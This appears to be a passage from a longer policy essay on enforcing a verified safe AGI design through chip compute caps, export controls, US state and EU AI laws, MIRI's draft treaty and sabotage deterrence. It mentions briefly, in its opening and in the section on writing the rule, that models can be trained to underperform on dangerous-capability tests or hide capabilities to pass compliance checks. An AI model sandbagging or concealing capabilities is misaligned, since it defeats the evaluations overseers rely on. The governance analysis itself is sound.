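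No chip can correct a bad specification or detect how people use the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Tests run during training don't fully solve the problem, because developers can train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and nobody has a robust way to rule this out.

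The best way to enforce a safe design with chip controls would probably be to have chips block any very large job that doesn't run the verified design. A developer who didn't want to use the design could still build small systems, but would need other chips to build a large one.

Petrie and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which authorities sign particular programs as safe and chips always allow them to run. They warn that permanent approval is risky because a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release. Approvals that expire would be wiser, even for a design proven safe, because people can easily specify the wrong goal.

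### Aguirre's caps and how they wear out

Aguirre wants governments to limit computation directly, whether or not a safe design exists. He proposes capping all the computation that goes into a model's output at 10^27 FLOP, more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. He would also cap the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 operations per second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 operations per second. Laws would set the caps, and functions in the chips would help enforce them.

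About 100,000 H100s running at full speed would reach the speed cap, and they would take 116 days to reach the cap on total computation. So the caps would affect only the largest data centres at first. Aguirre thinks they would probably prevent runaway self-improvement to superintelligence, but he doubts they would prevent a disruptive AGI unless the caps were quite low. Computation is only a rough guide to capability, which is itself only a rough guide to risk.

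Caps also become weaker as researchers find ways to get the same results with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

*t* = log 10 / log *r* years.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. Aguirre cites a historical figure of 2.5 for image recognition. Work published in December 2025 by Ho and colleagues and by MIRI supports a range of about 3 to 16.

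| Yearly efficiency gain | 10^26 FLOP falls to 10^25 after | 10^27 FLOP falls to 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

The right-hand column shows how soon a capability just under Aguirre's cap would fall below his reporting threshold. At sixteenfold gains, this would take less than two years, and a developer could then have the capability without telling the government.

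Regulators could keep lowering the cap. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, they would have to cut a cap of 10^27 operations to about 4.6 × 10^24 after three years to hold capability constant. Roughly 540 H100s running at full speed could do that much work in 100 days, so the rule would then affect universities and many ordinary companies as well as a few very large ones.

The cost of a given amount of hardware performance is also falling, by about 30% a year in a study Aguirre cites. Together with sixfold annual efficiency gains, that would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $12 million after one year and $1.4 million after two.

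These calculations assume that the trends continue. A cap might slow them, since researchers find some improvements by running large experiments. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a cap stays useful for only a few years unless someone keeps tightening it. That may be enough time to finish a safe design, but enforcement then has to last as long as anyone might build AGI another way. Aguirre accepts that his caps will become harder to maintain, and describes the benefit as valuable time and control over the process.

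### Export rules and chip sales

American chip policy aims mostly to keep chips from China, and it has both loosened and tightened within a year. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers for a 25% fee. The Commerce Department then replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Newsday noted that the change did not cover the more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips. But Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

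Some Chinese firms had been renting computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips. Since 19 November 2026, a rule on remote access has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at full speed, that many chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, more than twice Aguirre's threshold for reporting.

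The rule may not survive a challenge in court. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals.

Congress is also close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for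 half a century.

Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act would do little to enforce a safe design. It would help officials learn which country a chip is in, but not what it is computing, and American developers could still train on untracked chips at home. The bill does call for the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

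Petrie and colleagues had hoped that export controls would create demand for stronger chip security. They pointed to a January 2025 rule that would have required extensive protection at data centres in many countries from 2026. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it.

### Nvidia and China

Nvidia has softened its opposition. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). When Nvidia announced its monitoring service that December, it stressed that installation was optional for customers.

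On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the service compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate three days later. Nvidia also promised physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia now says it trusts Congress and the administration to decide which chips can go to countries of concern, and how many.

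China has reason to distrust chips that another government can track. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Relations worsened in November 2026, when press reports linked Huang to a suspected Chinese spy and politicians in Washington cited the reports to push for the three bills. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the espionage allegations unfounded and said they were meant to smear Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

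### Chips already sold

Manufacturers can't remotely add most of the proposed functions to the millions of chips already in data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest fitting seals and cameras to existing machines, or updating the firmware of processors already inside them. Both options require either the owner's cooperation or an inspector on site.

Laws can cover chips already in use more easily than new hardware features can. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the November rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to restricted customers. Whistleblowers might help too. A bill that passed the Senate in May 2026 would pay them 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their reports of illegal exports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

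A rule for new chips would gradually cover most of the world's computing power but still leave defectors with more than enough. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will make up only about 6% of the total after three years. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, each of them will by then be able to do 216 times as much useful AI work, so a system that takes 10,000 of them now would take about 46.

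### Privacy, security and power

A system that tracks chips and records their use could be used for surveillance. Aguirre replies that only a handful of large companies would have obligations, and that overseers would need usage data but no access to the models themselves. Petrie and colleagues add that the chips could do most checks locally and report only the result, though they concede that inspections require a register of who owns which chips and where they are. These answers are good for a company with 100,000 chips but less reassuring over the long run, because a falling cap would bring more and more people under the system.

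Nvidia objects that a kill switch would give hackers a way in, and that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". FlexHEGs would not be secret, since anyone could examine the design, and the part that destroys a chip would have no remote connection. But if every chip needed a regular licence, an attacker who stole the signing keys could still issue licences to anyone, and one who blocked renewals could shut down data centres around the world. Letting chips fall back to a basic set of permitted uses would limit the damage from blocked renewals.

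The most serious objection is that whoever sets the rules for the world's AI chips would have enormous power. A government could use licences to punish critics or protect favoured companies. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse", and suggest that several major states should have to approve each rule. Alternatively, the chips could be used only to verify what people do, leaving enforcement to courts and governments. Aguirre concedes that his plan would look a lot like nationalising computation, but he thinks this is safer than letting governments merge with the companies that own the most powerful AI.

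Shared control is the better safeguard because a group of rival states would find it harder to abuse the system, but they would also find it harder to agree on an urgent change. If one state vetoed every licence for a safe design because a competitor had developed it, the chips would enforce the veto just as they would enforce a safety rule.

Petrie and colleagues note that a state able to make its own advanced chips could gradually resume producing them without the guarantees, so even rules enforced in hardware would not bind it permanently. Current American policy gives China a strong reason to develop that ability. Denying China foreign chips may slow its AI developers for some years, but Nvidia's tracking software and America's export rules will not cover the chips it learns to make for itself.

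## What national laws require

Controls on chips reach developers only indirectly. A government could instead order developers to use the safe design, much as Hibbard proposed in 2003. None of the main AI laws passed by December 2026 does this. Most require a company to explain how it manages serious risks and then to do what it said. A company could comply in full and still build an AGI without the safe design.

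### Design, result and process

A law can prescribe a design, a result or a process. In hotel fire safety, for example, a design rule requires a sprinkler in every room. A result rule requires that every guest can get out within five minutes, and lets the owner choose the method. A process rule requires the owner to study the fire risks, write a plan, follow it and keep records.

A design rule is easy to enforce because inspectors can count sprinklers, but it does harm if legislators choose the wrong design. A result rule avoids that mistake as long as someone can measure the result. When nobody knows the best design or can measure the result, which is roughly the case with AI, legislators tend to use a process rule, but a hotel can fully comply with a process rule and still have a bad plan.

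Hibbard's draft was a design rule because it required every powerful learning machine to have one particular value. A law requiring a verified safe design would also be a design rule.

American legislatures have passed two result rules for AI, and neither took effect. California's SB 1047 (2024) would have forbidden developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group to reconsider the issue, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed.

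New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which contained a similar ban, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one modelled on California's new law. It removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

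### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the template for the other two state laws. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

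A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. To count, the incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

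The framework has to cover models that the company uses only internally, and every three months the company sends the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from that use. These requirements are useful for AGI because a dangerous system could do damage before its release.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. So if a developer wrote the verified design into its framework, the state could fine it for building anything else. But the developer could remove the design if it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. A company bound only by its own framework can therefore weaken a promise that becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

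New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the requirement doesn't license models on the basis of safety. A company that doesn't file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of a large developer's revenue.

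Illinois went further in July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference between the three laws, since California and New York require no independent audits. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law left them out.

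The Illinois terms are better than those OpenAI gave its assessors in November. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The company may still forbid copying and note-taking, and it can redact trade secrets from the published report.

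The auditor, however, checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements, which include following its own framework. An honest auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company with a poor framework.

California returned to the subject with SB 813, which sets up a state framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September 2026. A related bill, AB 1405, provides for a register where AI auditors can enrol and the public can report misconduct.

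Both measures should make competent auditors easier to find, but they would not make a developer hire one. BSA, a trade group for software companies, warned that SB 813 could lead California away from international standards. A developer with a verified design would then face a higher alignment tax if it had to satisfy several states' verifiers, each with its own standard for an acceptable proof.

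### Washington

When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, he said Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but were unwilling, Capitol News Illinois reported. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have essentially created a national framework without federal action. This is about right for a company that operates in all three.

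The national framework is fragile, though. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would set a uniform national standard. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as model cards (published descriptions of each model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would extend audits to the whole country, but its requirements would still be process rules. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it is no substitute for such a law in the meantime.

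### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, Article 101 has allowed the Commission to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

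The Commission can also require better safeguards, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market if it evaluates the model and finds serious grounds for concern about systemic risk. No American state gave itself this power in these laws. An official who thought the verified design was the only adequate safeguard could use it to press a company to adopt that design or leave Europe.

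A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance with the Act, is closer to a result rule. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, and Meta declined. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The AI Act does not cover research on a model before it reaches the market, and it exempts systems built solely for defence or national security. A developer that kept an AGI to itself could therefore avoid most of the Act. The state laws would still apply, because they cover anyone who trains a large enough model.

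China's main binding rules on these systems, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, date from August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. Output must respect "core socialist values" and avoid discrimination, among other things. The Measures set no compute threshold and impose no duty to prevent loss of control. A government-backed safety framework, revised in September 2025, discusses that danger but is non-binding guidance.

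| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | 3% of turnover or €15m | European Commission | Process, with a power to withdraw models |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500m | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | $1m per violation | Attorney General | Process |
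| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | $1m, then $3m per violation | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services | Process |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in California | As in New York, plus annual audits from 2028 | $1m, then $3m per violation | Attorney General; Emergency Management Agency | Process |
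| SB 813 (California) | Independent verifiers | Meet state criteria | Not a penalty on developers | Government Operations Agency | Support for process rules |
| Interim Measures (China) | Providers of public generative AI services | Security assessment, algorithm filing, control of content | Suspension of service | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Process, with result rules for content |

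The Illinois fines in the table come from the version of the bill that the Senate passed.

These fines are small compared with the value of a successful AGI. In the five-team race, even with the alignment tax halved, the fine had to equal 30% of the value of a successful AI. A $3 million fine reaches that level only if a successful AGI is worth no more than $10 million, and a fine of 3% of turnover only if it is worth no more than a tenth of one year's sales. Several violations would raise the total, but the gap is very large. State fines apply when a company breaks its own framework or misleads the public, so a company that openly rejected the safe design might owe nothing.

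### Four developers on 1 January 2027

Suppose someone publishes a verified safe design on New Year's Day 2027, and four developers read it.

California and New York would require a large American company that trains models with 5 × 10^26 operations to explain in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A newly published design would be neither, but if it later became a standard, the company would have to address it. A paragraph explaining why the company preferred its own method would probably be enough. Until its framework requirement starts in 2028, Illinois would require only a disclosure statement. If the company sold its models in Europe, the European Commission could ask harder questions and could eventually force a model off the market there.

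The state laws would punish this company for *falsely claiming* to use the design, because they forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives customers some protection, since they cannot easily check the claim themselves.

**A European open-weight developer** trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The model is below the threshold in the American state laws, so they don't apply. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. So this developer, like the American company, must test the model and reduce its risks but need not use the proven safe design. If the Commission later ordered it to withdraw the model, the copies people had already downloaded would remain.

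If the developer had stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations, it would have avoided the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission specifically designated the model. If it had also released the model under an open licence, it would have had to provide little more than a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The smaller run takes about 11 days on 10,000 H100s, and the larger one takes about 35.

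**A Chinese company that serves only China** has no duties under the AI Act, since it puts nothing on the European market. The New York and Illinois laws apply to activity in those states. California's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no presence there. In China, the company needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if it offers the model to the public. If it uses an AGI only for its own research, even China's Interim Measures don't apply.

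A small unregistered group with 1,000 second-hand H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is below every threshold in the table. If the group never releases its system, it does not have to report to anyone.

Suppose instead that the group somehow trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It would then be a frontier developer under California law and would have to publish basic facts about any model it released and report serious incidents. But the civil penalties in all three state laws apply only to *large* frontier developers, and the group would not count as large because it has no revenue. If it failed to meet these duties, it would break the law but could not be fined under it.

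So all four developers could lawfully ignore the design on the day it was published. The laws would at least require the first two to explain that decision, but the Chinese company and the small group are more like the defectors people worry about.

### Suing a developer that ignored the design

Older law might put more pressure on the American company than the new statutes do. In 1932 a federal appeals court heard a case about two tugs, one of them the *T. J. Hooper*, that lost barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution.

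In many American states, someone injured by a product can show that its design was defective by pointing to a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the harm. A published design that had been proved safe would be excellent evidence of such an alternative, especially if it was cheap to use. The three state laws do not displace these claims, because the duties they impose add to those under other laws.

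A large damages award could deter a company far more than a $3 million fine. But courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product, and people can't sue until an injury has occurred. Liability therefore works well against failures that hurt some people and leave the courts functioning, but it does very little to prevent an AGI from killing everyone. A group with no money also has little to lose from a lawsuit.

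### Why the rule is hard to write

A legislature that wanted to close these gaps could write "nobody may build an unsafe AGI". That rule would cover exactly the right systems, but usually nobody could tell whether a developer had broken it until the system did harm. Forbidding an "unreasonable risk", as SB 1047 did, would let a court act earlier, but the court would have to decide how likely a disaster was, with experts for each side and no accepted way to calculate the answer.

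The other option is to use things that an inspector can measure. The rule then needs a test *T* for whether it applies to a system, and a test *P* for whether the system complies. It requires:

*for every system x, if T(x), then P(x).*

The legislature wants every AGI to be safe. Obeying the rule guarantees this only if every AGI meets *T* and every system that meets *P* is safe. The first condition would fail if an AGI were trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below an American threshold of 10^26. The second fails if *P* is a test that a dangerous model can pass, perhaps by hiding what it can do.

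A verified safe design would help greatly with the second condition. If *P* means "follows the design", the proof shows that everything meeting *P* is safe, as long as the specification is right and the proof's assumptions hold. Once someone published such a design, legislators could therefore write a much better rule than they can today.

The proof doesn't help set the threshold *T*. Nobody has a definition of AGI that an inspector can apply before training, so the law has to use computing power or some other stand-in. The legislature could lower the threshold to 10^23 operations as a precaution, but 1,000 H100s can do that much in little more than a day. The rule would then require proofs of AGI safety for many harmless programs.

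Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Computing power does well on all three criteria, but a test can meet them and still miss dangerous systems. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, whereas in Europe the Commission can change the threshold itself and designate models below it. These thresholds will need repeated updates because efficiency gains weaken them, just as they weaken caps on chips.

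### Whether process rules are good enough

Process rules have been a reasonable choice so far, because a company that discovers a mistake like Hibbard's can change its method without waiting for a new law.

Process rules also produce evidence that legislators could use to see where companies' frameworks are failing and write better laws. Starting in 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of serious incidents. New York must do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for managing these risks who tell the authorities about a serious danger.

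The case against these laws is that they forbid so little. A developer could write in its framework that it considers verified designs unnecessary, follow the framework exactly, and pass its Illinois audit. The California legislature acknowledged this in its findings, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The best argument for process rules is that the science is unsettled, and a verified design would settle an important part of it. Even then, the laws would require developers to describe their methods but not to use the safe one. Legislators would have to pass new requirements, which is slow compared with the typical lead at the frontier of seven weeks. SB 53 took effect almost a year after it was introduced. The RAISE Act will take effect about a year and a half after it first passed, and Illinois allowed about the same time between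 signing its law and the first audits.

A legislature could prepare by passing a law that takes effect once a named body of experts certifies a design. Every developer above the threshold would then have to use that design or prove that its own method was at least as safe. Some building codes already work this way, giving an approved solution but allowing builders to use another if they can show that it meets the code's requirements. Allowing alternatives would keep the law from locking in the first design, and the expert body could withdraw its approval if someone found a flaw. Companies would lobby hard over who was appointed to that body.

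Even that law would probably not apply to the government that passed it. New York and Illinois limit their laws to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, and all three states exclude the lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk. These limits and Europe's exemption for defence and national security leave out some of the projects with the most money and the strongest reasons to hurry.

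## International agreements and threats of sabotage

States would have to restrain each other to bind everyone who might build AGI, including foreign companies and governments themselves. They could sign a treaty, threaten to sabotage one another's projects, or offer technology in exchange for restraint.

A country that stops alone gains very little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

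### MIRI's draft treaty

A fifteen-article draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely. Article I forbids the parties from developing superintelligence by any means. Because nobody knows which step would produce superintelligence, the parties also promise not to allow work that brings it materially closer. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission counts as trying to build a superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what a developer intended.

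Article III would put the United States and China in charge as the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day. It could change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Article IV sets the limits on training.

| Size of training run | Rule |
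|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may go ahead without permission |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may do it without a special exemption |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Nobody may do it without a special exemption |

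The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because they expect algorithms to improve, and they admit that all their numbers are guesses. The limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from making existing open-weight models much more capable.

Articles V to VII cover chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would watch how owners used the chips, and owners would have to switch them off if the inspectors couldn't tell what they were being used for. The parties would also monitor chip factories and normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside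 the treaty.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, the prohibited level. But they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. On the same assumptions, 100 hidden H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about four months.

The most controversial part is probably Article VIII, which restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary because efficiency gains would otherwise weaken the training limits, just as they weaken caps on chips. They use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that first requires training at the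 upper limit would be reachable without permission in a little over four years. A single invention can also bring sudden progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold.

Article IX's plan for enforcing the research rules relies on few people having the right skills. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also pay people to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists. These measures might work against large companies, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI. *Imposing FAI* raises concerns about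 a similar case, in which AGI needs only the right algorithms and code.

### Catching and stopping violators

Article X allows up to twenty surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it.

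The draft partly makes up for this by having both powers run their own intelligence operations and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be very useful because people who work on a secret project may fear it themselves.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, has argued that AI agents that don't follow the law weaken treaties. A government that wants to cheat on a treaty now needs many people to break the law for it, and any of them might refuse or talk. Obedient AI agents may soon be able to do much of that work, which would leave the government with fewer potential informers. Agents designed to refuse illegal orders would help preserve this check, as long as the government couldn't easily retrain them.

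If the parties catch a violator, they can demand more monitoring, confiscate chips or impose sanctions. Article XII lets any party take "protective actions" as a last resort. These include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

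Scher and colleagues point to precedents such as Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These are evidence that states are willing to attack a dangerous programme, but not that every country will accept the attack. Countries outside the treaty would have made no promise not to retaliate, so a nuclear-armed country that refused to join could treat the bombing of its data centres as an ordinary act of war.

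Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt object to bans for a different reason. They argue that if some countries violate a ban, development moves to less careful countries, while the careful ones obey and lose their researchers and their lead. A ban may therefore leave AGI in worse hands than having no ban would.

This objection is strong against a ban that countries can ignore with little consequence. It is weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, because a country outside the treaty would have trouble buying advanced chips and might lose its data centres to an attack. The objection would become strong again if someone found a way to build AGI with few chips, because the treaty would still restrain the countries that obeyed it but violators would be very hard to find.

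### How the halt would end

The draft is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions when:

- alignment researchers have a record of solving problems that goes back years;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
- strong controls limit misuse and the spread of dangerous AI;
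- a globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

A verified safe design could do a lot to help experts agree. But it would not have a years-long track record when it first appeared, and it would do little to limit misuse or set up a global project. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the halt.

The draft treaty contains three procedures that could permit a safe design, although none of its fifteen articles explains how anyone would certify one. The technical body could add the design's methods to its approved list, which would allow training runs of up to 10^24 operations. Its director could grant an exemption for larger runs, which the United States or China could veto. The Executive Council could also amend the treaty by consensus. Other countries could recommend an amendment but could not vote on it.

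The draft agreement would almost certainly need an amendment to allow a superintelligent Friendly AI. It defines superintelligence by whether a system *could* plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, regardless of its goals, so even a perfectly benevolent system with that ability would be illegal.

So the American and Chinese governments would, in practice, decide whether the design was safe. Each would have good reason to look for mistakes, since the other might have hidden something in the specification. But either could also block a sound design if it expected the other to benefit more. Independent mathematicians could check the proof, but they couldn't make the two governments accept it.

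If both did accept it, the globally monitored project would probably build it, and everyone else would remain under the ban. This would solve much of the enforcement problem, because there would be no later developers to persuade. Most of the work would still be keeping the ban intact while the project ran.

The draft would also make it difficult to publish the design. A design for a safe AGI is still a design for an AGI, so the technical body might well classify it as banned research. Nobody could then legally publish or teach it, and the inventor in *Imposing FAI* could go to prison for doing so. Article IX asks each country to set up a secure place for reporting accidental discoveries, and someone who had found a safe design would probably have to report it there.

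### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states might restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could secretly interfere with a training run or bomb the data centre.

States have two reasons to sabotage a rival's AI project. The project might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control, and its government could then use the AI against other states. Hendrycks and colleagues think leading states are already close to a situation in which each faces this threat of sabotage from the others, whether or not any of them has announced a policy.

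The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. The timing is different with AI. A nuclear power can wait until it has been hit, but a state facing a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds. It therefore needs to know:

- that the project exists and where its computers are;
- how close the project is to giving its owner a decisive advantage;
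- whether an act of sabotage has set it back.

Finding a project's computers is much easier than judging its progress, because a breakthrough in software may not change anything a satellite can see. The damage from sabotage can also be hard to assess if the project keeps copies of its model elsewhere.

Mistakes in either direction would be dangerous. Suppose a state watches 100 foreign projects, one of which is about to succeed. Its spies have a 90% chance of recognising that project and a 5% chance of wrongly raising the alarm about each of the others. On average, they will raise about six alarms, and only about 15% of these will be correct. If the state attacks after every alarm, it will mostly attack harmless projects, but if it waits for better evidence, it may act too late. These numbers are hypothetical, but the problem arises whenever dangerous projects are rare compared with harmless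 ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could make the situation more stable by telling each other how they would escalate, giving each other some view into their data centres, and building those data centres far from cities. They also suggest that states track chips and protect model weights to keep AI away from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage would not restrain.

Critics have focused on what states can see. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *AI Frontiers* in 2025 that deterring superintelligence has an observability problem. David Abecassis, who worked on MIRI's draft, argued the same year that MAIM would need changes to meet the conditions for successful deterrence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in the article *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

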